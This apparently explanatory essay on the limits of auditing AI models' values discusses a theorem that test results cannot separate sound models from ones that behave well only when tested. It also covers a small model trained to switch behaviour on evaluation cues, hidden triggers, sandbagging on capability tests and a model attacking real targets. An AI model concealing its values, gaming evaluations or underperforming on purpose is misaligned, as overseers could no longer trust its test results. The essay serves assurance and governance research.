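- What exact claim did the auditor examine, and who worded it? "The tool is fair" is too vague to audit, while "selection rates for men and women differ by less than two percentage points" can turn out to be false.
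- Which version did the auditor examine, and how did they confirm that customers use the same one?
- Which facts did the auditor establish directly, and which did they accept from the company?
- How many working days did the auditor have, and did they have the model's reasoning, its internal data and a version without safeguards?
- Would the methods have found the problem if it existed? The best evidence is how often they found known faults in other models.
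- Does the conclusion rest on what the model can't do, on how it tends to behave, or on safeguards around it? If it rests on the first, the reader has learned little about the model's values.
- What did the company remove from the report, and did any conclusion depend on it?
- What change would invalidate the findings, and has it already happened?

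## Whether a model's values can be verified at all

Even an auditor with months of access learns about a model mostly by watching how it behaves in tests. Some critics argue that this kind of evidence can never verify a model's values, whoever collects it. Their objection doesn't depend on disputes about whose values count, or on doubts about whether models have stable values. Suppose everyone agreed on the standard and the model's priorities never wavered. The argument would still run as follows:

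1. An assessor can observe a model in only a limited number of test situations.
2. A model's values also affect what it does in situations that nobody tested.
3. Tests usually differ from real use in ways that a model can pick up, such as tidier wording or an unusual system prompt.
4. A model with bad values could behave well wherever those signs appear and badly elsewhere. Its test results would then match those of a model with good values.
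5. More tests with the same signs would produce more of the same results, so they can't show which of the two models the assessor has.

### The non-identifiability theorem

Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable if different values of it would produce the same data. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves that a model's values can be non-identifiable in this sense. The proof uses the following terms:

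- θ is a hypothesis about the model's values, which fixes how the model would behave in every possible interaction.
- E is an evaluation, which covers a finite set of interactions.
- z is any information that the model has and that is correlated with being tested.
- π_θ(a | h, z) is the probability that a model with values θ takes action a, given the interaction so far, h, and the information z.
- P_θ(D) is the probability that the evaluation produces the results D if the model has values θ.

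Two hypotheses, θ and θ′, are behaviourally equivalent under E if P_θ(D) = P_θ′(D) for every possible D. An assessor can verify θ under E only if no other hypothesis is equivalent to it.

The theorem assumes that the evaluator sees the model's behaviour only in the finite set of interactions that E covers, that models can base their behaviour on z, and that two hypotheses imply the same behaviour throughout the evaluation but different behaviour outside it. Under these assumptions, nobody can use the results of E to tell the two hypotheses apart.

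The probability of any test transcript is the product of the probabilities of the evaluator's messages and of the model's replies, averaged over the values of z that can occur in the test. The probabilities of the evaluator's messages are the same for both models. By the third assumption, so are those of the replies, so both models produce every transcript with equal probability.

The argument is valid, but its conclusion depends almost entirely on the third assumption. The theorem shows what follows if a badly motivated model matches a good one throughout a test, but not how likely that is. It also applies to only one evaluation at a time. For any given test there may be a bad model that passes it, but a different test might include a situation where that model behaves differently. A model would have to recognise every possible test to pass them all.

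Santos-Grueiro illustrates the problem with a simulation in which an agent crosses a grid containing lava. One agent always avoids the lava, while another takes a risky shortcut when it sees few guardrails. When guardrails were always present, the two failed at almost the same rate in 100,000 test runs each (0.009% and 0.008%). When guardrails were present only half the time, the cautious agent failed in 0.024% of runs and the other in 48.4%.

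He also trained a small open-weight language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on about 1,500 examples. It learned to output the label "refuse" when its system prompt announced an evaluation and "comply" when the prompt announced real use. With the system prompts used in training, it chose the intended label every time, even for new requests. This shows that someone with few resources can build a model whose behaviour depends on signs of a test.

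The demonstration is weak evidence about whether ordinary training would produce such a model by accident. Santos-Grueiro argues that it counts against the idea that training favours simpler, consistent behaviour. But the training examples explicitly rewarded both halves of the switch, so they weren't a fair test of that idea. The model also produced only labels, not harmful actions.

Rewording the system prompts broke the switch. Across 2,880 reworded cases, the model gave the intended label in 15.9% and no valid label in two-thirds. Santos-Grueiro takes this as further evidence that good results under standard test prompts are a poor guide to the underlying behaviour. The result also shows that this model didn't conceal its switch well, since a tester who varied the wording would have noticed that something was wrong.

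### What 1,000 clean tests can change

Some arithmetic shows which possibilities testing can exclude. Suppose that, before testing, an assessor believes there is a 90% chance that a model is sound and never commits a violation. The assessor gives a 5% chance to an open violator, which commits a violation in 1% of tests, and 5% to a perfect concealer, which commits violations only in real use. The model then commits no violations in 1,000 tests.

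Bayes' rule multiplies each starting belief by the probability of the observed result, then divides by the total. A sound model and a perfect concealer both pass with certainty. The open violator passes with a probability of 0.99^1,000, or about 0.00004. The new belief in the concealer is

0.05 / (0.90 + 0.05 × 0.00004 + 0.05) ≈ 0.053, or 5.3%

| Clean tests | Sound | Open violator | Perfect concealer |
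|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| 100 | 92.9% | 1.9% | 5.2% |
| 1,000 | 94.7% | 0.0002% | 5.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 94.7% | Practically zero | 5.3% |

The tests have all but excluded the open violator, but the sound model is still 18 times as likely as the concealer, just as it was at the start. The 5% starting belief has to come from something other than the tests, such as what the assessor knows about how the developer trained the model.

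A long record of clean tests can even be a reason for suspicion. Suppose a sound model makes an honest mistake in 0.1% of tests, while the concealer is careful enough never to make one. The estimated probability that the model is the concealer rises to about 13% after 1,000 clean tests and about 89% after 5,000. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) found similar effects in models of nuclear power and self-driving car safety. In some cases where test runs might not be independent, seeing no failures justified less confidence than seeing a few.

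Tests can miss failures that nobody has concealed. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that its makers rarely test in snow but sell to someone who drives in snow every day. If a trigger for bad behaviour appears in one in 100,000 randomly chosen tests, a tester needs about 300,000 tests for a 95% chance of encountering it at least once.

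Srivastava also calculates how wrong an estimate of real-world harm can be. If the trigger appears in a share ε of tests and a share δ of real use, where it always causes harm, then after m random tests the worst-case expected error of any estimate is at least

(δ/4) × (1 − ε)^m

If a trigger appears in 20% of one customer's use but only one in 100,000 test inputs, this is about 4.9 percentage points with 3,000 tests. The calculation assumes that the model looks exactly like a safe one whenever the trigger is absent. Srivastava acknowledges that it doesn't show that typical models behave this way.

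### Comparing laws with the access that evaluators have

These limits matter more in practice if laws rely on claims about a model's hidden tendencies, as Seth and Sankarapu argue they do. They compared 21 governance instruments with the evidence that independent evaluators can collect. The instruments include the AI Act, NIST's framework, California's SB 53, guidelines from countries such as India and Japan, AI companies' voluntary frameworks, and SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed.

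An assurance is called "fragile" if an independent party can't repeat the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence is the wrong kind to support the claim. A fragile assurance may still be true. For example, a developer that claims its model has no hidden objective, based on 3,000 clean conversations, may be right by luck.

For each instrument, Seth and Sankarapu recorded what it explicitly requires and what evidence it accepts. They also inferred what would have to be true of a model for the requirement to make sense. They then placed the accepted evidence on a five-level scale of access:

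- questions put to the model
- documents about the model
- limited access to internal data, such as activations
- full access to the weights, training data and training process
- access that only a state can compel

Finally, they judged whether evaluators such as METR and Apollo could check the claims with the access they usually get. Green means that evaluators routinely can, amber that they could with special arrangements, and red that the necessary access isn't in use at scale. No instrument was green throughout, and most were amber. Singapore's testing scheme, AI Verify, did best because it mostly covers properties that testers can measure. Three entries were red: SB 53, the vetoed SB 1047, and a group of the AI Act's high-risk articles.

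Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that their coding is partly a judgement about what access evaluators ought to have. They checked only four of the 21 entries against the primary legal texts. Their inferences about what each law presupposes are probably more subjective. They marked SB 53 red and Article 55 of the AI Act amber, although they coded both as accepting the same evidence, behavioural tests and documents. SB 53 got the worse rating because they inferred from its duty to report on catastrophic risks that a developer must establish the absence of hidden objectives. They also say SB 53 has no civil penalties, but it does.

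Seth and Sankarapu accept behavioural evidence for limits on bias and robustness, and for showing that a model has a capability. That seems right for the CV-screening tool. Even if its model recognised every bias test, employers could compare selection rates among real applicants, and the theorem does not apply once assessors observe the real use itself. Such monitoring works for harms people can detect and correct in time, but it would be a poor way to discover that a model was waiting for a chance to sabotage a power grid.

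### Proof of absence or a judgement about risk

The legal texts mostly require less than Seth and Sankarapu infer. Article 55 requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks, and under the Code of Practice they should justify why the remaining risk is acceptable. Article 9 requires makers of high-risk systems to make a similar judgement. None of these provisions requires proof that a model has no hidden objective.

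Article 14 is less clear-cut, because it requires people to be able to interpret a high-risk system's output correctly. Seth and Sankarapu think this assumes people can see something of the model's internals. But the article refers to the interpretation tools available, and a recruiter can correctly treat a score as a rough ranking without knowing how the model's weights produced it.

Seth and Sankarapu anticipate this reply. They accept that many laws deliberately require an accountable process instead of a verified outcome, but argue that the legal texts still overstate what such a process can deliver. This argument is hard to reconcile with the wording of the AI Act and SB 53.

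Seth and Sankarapu's argument is much stronger against the developer's own reasoning. Suppose a developer tells the AI Office that the risk of sabotage is acceptable because its model has no inclination to sabotage anything. The law didn't require that claim, but the developer now has to support it, and clean test results aren't enough. If the developer argues that the model can't reach any important system, the developer needs evidence about access, which is much easier to check. Seth and Sankarapu recommend that regulators set different standards of evidence for claims that testers can measure and claims that a hidden property is absent. Regulators could do this without changing the Act.

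### How realistic perfect concealment is

Testing can't detect the concealer in the example because it is assumed never to slip. If it slipped in only 0.1% of tests, 1,000 clean results would lower the probability that the model is a concealer from 5% to about 2%, and 5,000 would lower it to about 0.04%. Existing models do slip. Auditors have found planted objectives, and Claude Mythos 5 wrote down its reasons for attacking real targets.

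Santos-Grueiro's own mathematics also limits what a concealer can do. If V is the largest difference between test and real use in the probability of any behaviour, then

V ≤ √(2I)

where I measures how much the model's information reveals about which of the two it is in. (The unit is the nat, the natural-logarithm version of the bit.) If the model has no clue at all, I is zero and its behaviour must be the same in both. To guarantee a difference of at most one percentage point, I would have to be no more than 0.00005. Models already distinguish tests from real conversations far too well for that, so at present the bound permits large differences without showing that they exist.

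Developers could try to make models less sensitive to these clues. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, trained two open-weight models while penalising internal patterns that let a probe detect whether the model was being tested. This reduced several planted failures, such as agreeing with users on false scientific claims, without measurably harming performance on the intended tasks. But in some cases the failure faded while the probe could still detect the clue, and in others a stronger penalty brought the failure back. Santos-Grueiro concludes that such training can make concealment harder but can't rule it out.

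So the reply refutes the view that clean tests of today's models are worthless, but it doesn't give a regulator a guarantee, especially against deliberate sabotage. Srivastava describes a hidden trigger, protected by cryptography, that no tester with realistic computing power could find just by questioning the model. Somebody would have to build such a trigger on purpose, so the best defence may be to control who can alter the model during training.

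### Whether internal evidence can separate the cases

The theorem covers only evidence from behaviour. As Santos-Grueiro points out, two models that give identical answers may compute them differently, and an assessor who can see the activations might be able to tell the models apart. The model that passed 1,000 tests has a 5.3% probability of being a perfect concealer, and passing a million more behavioural tests would not change that. Suppose an internal check detects 60% of perfect concealers and wrongly flags 2% of sound models. If it flags this model, the probability rises to 62.5%, and if it doesn't, the probability falls to about 2.2%.

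Nobody knows the detection rate for a model that really conceals its values, though, because researchers usually estimate such rates on models with planted behaviours. *Would this change your answer?*, a 2026 paper on evaluating explanations of models' behaviour, cautions that these results may not carry over to behaviour that arises naturally. The three tools that Sheshadri and colleagues found most useful in AuditBench also did not include internal tools.

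Seth and Sankarapu propose a trial that would combine three kinds of internal evidence about a specific, testable claim, such as that a model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons. The developer would supply a probe that recognises dangerous requests. The developer would also alter the model's internal components to find which ones the refusals depend on, and show that the relevant pattern emerged during safety training. An outside verifier would rerun everything in a secure computing environment, against thresholds fixed in advance, and publish the result even if the check failed.

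They consider the strongest objection to their plan to be that it would only replace one fragile assurance with another. A developer could train its model to produce a convincing internal pattern that has little effect on its behavior. Requiring three kinds of evidence makes this harder, but not impossible. The secure checks are also feasible today only for fairly small models, with roughly 7 to 70 billion weights, and some are not yet feasible for the largest. Internal evidence can therefore overcome the theorem's limit in principle, but in practice it can only shift an assessor's confidence.

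### Arguing from limited capability or safeguards

A developer can also make a safety case that doesn't rely on the model's values. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) separates two ways of arguing from capability. One is that the model couldn't cause serious harm however anyone used it, and the other is that it could, but controls stop it. The paper counts a model's trained refusals as support for the first argument, which confuses what the model tends to do with what it can do.

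Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro argues that to cause severe harm covertly, a model would need both the stealth of a very skilled human and a basic awareness of its own situation. It uses tests to support the claim that Gemini lacks at least one of these. If the argument is sound, Gemini can't covertly cause severe harm, whatever its values are.

An outside team of six spent about four person-months examining Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini lacks the abilities needed for scheming. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026), they praised the argument for being unusually explicit and for avoiding the harder problem of proving alignment. They judged the tests to be moderate evidence that Gemini lacked these abilities on the tasks Google DeepMind designed, but only weak evidence that it lacked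 them in real use.

The reviewers also questioned whether severe harm requires stealth. In 2024, one faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million when faulty software sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. Neither failure involved concealment. A model with the right access could presumably do similar damage through a single change that people approved.

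A model could also conceal its abilities by underperforming on purpose in a capability test, and Barrett and colleagues found no proof that Gemini hadn't done so. Concealment is a weaker objection to capability tests than to tests of values, because a model that can consistently deceive skilled testers must already have some of the abilities in question, and testers can train or prompt it to do its best. But a capability argument still needs some evidence about the model's honesty.

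Capability arguments also stop holding as models improve. Barrett and colleagues observe that developers are working to improve many of the abilities whose absence these arguments rely on. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a safety case for a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5, and anticipates that any future version would drop the argument from inability. METR's agreement with Anthropic about the risk from Anthropic's models has the same weakness.

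Arguments based on safeguards can hold for longer, but they require evidence that the safeguards work against a capable model. The reviewers warn that a model can act faster than human employees, repeat the same error across many copies, and produce more output than people can check. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which criticises research on scheming in AI models, argues that a capable model that doesn't tend to scheme poses a risk "of a different order" from one that does, because people can tell a compliant model what to do. If so, a model's values still matter when safeguards improve, though less depends on them.

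### Licensing without proof

Defenders of behavioural testing can point out that society already permits many things whose safety nobody has proved. The usual example is aviation, where regulators approve aircraft that depend on software. Yet *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) concluded that testing alone couldn't establish that such software was reliable enough. Showing with 95% confidence that it fails less than once in a billion hours would take about three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years.

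Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that assuring a critical system also requires a thorough understanding of its internal design and operation. Engineers can explain what each part of a flight control program is for, but nobody can do this for the weights of a large language model. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) similarly concludes that road testing can support claims that self-driving cars are extremely reliable only if other evidence already justifies very strong confidence.

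Medicine may be a closer parallel, since doctors used general anaesthetics for more than a century without fully understanding how they work, relying largely on observed results. But a language model, unlike an anaesthetic, might act differently because it is being tested. Seth and Sankarapu add that the ways aviation and medicine fail are fairly well understood, and that physics and chemistry limit what can go wrong.

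The comparison supports allowing a model on the market without proof of its values, but it doesn't justify the confidence people have in an airliner. Regulators in other industries also make approval conditional. They restrict what a product may do, inspect the company as well as the product, and withdraw permission after serious failures. The European Commission can similarly restrict or recall a general-purpose model. These powers are most useful for harms that start small, because a regulator can act on the first cases before many more people suffer.
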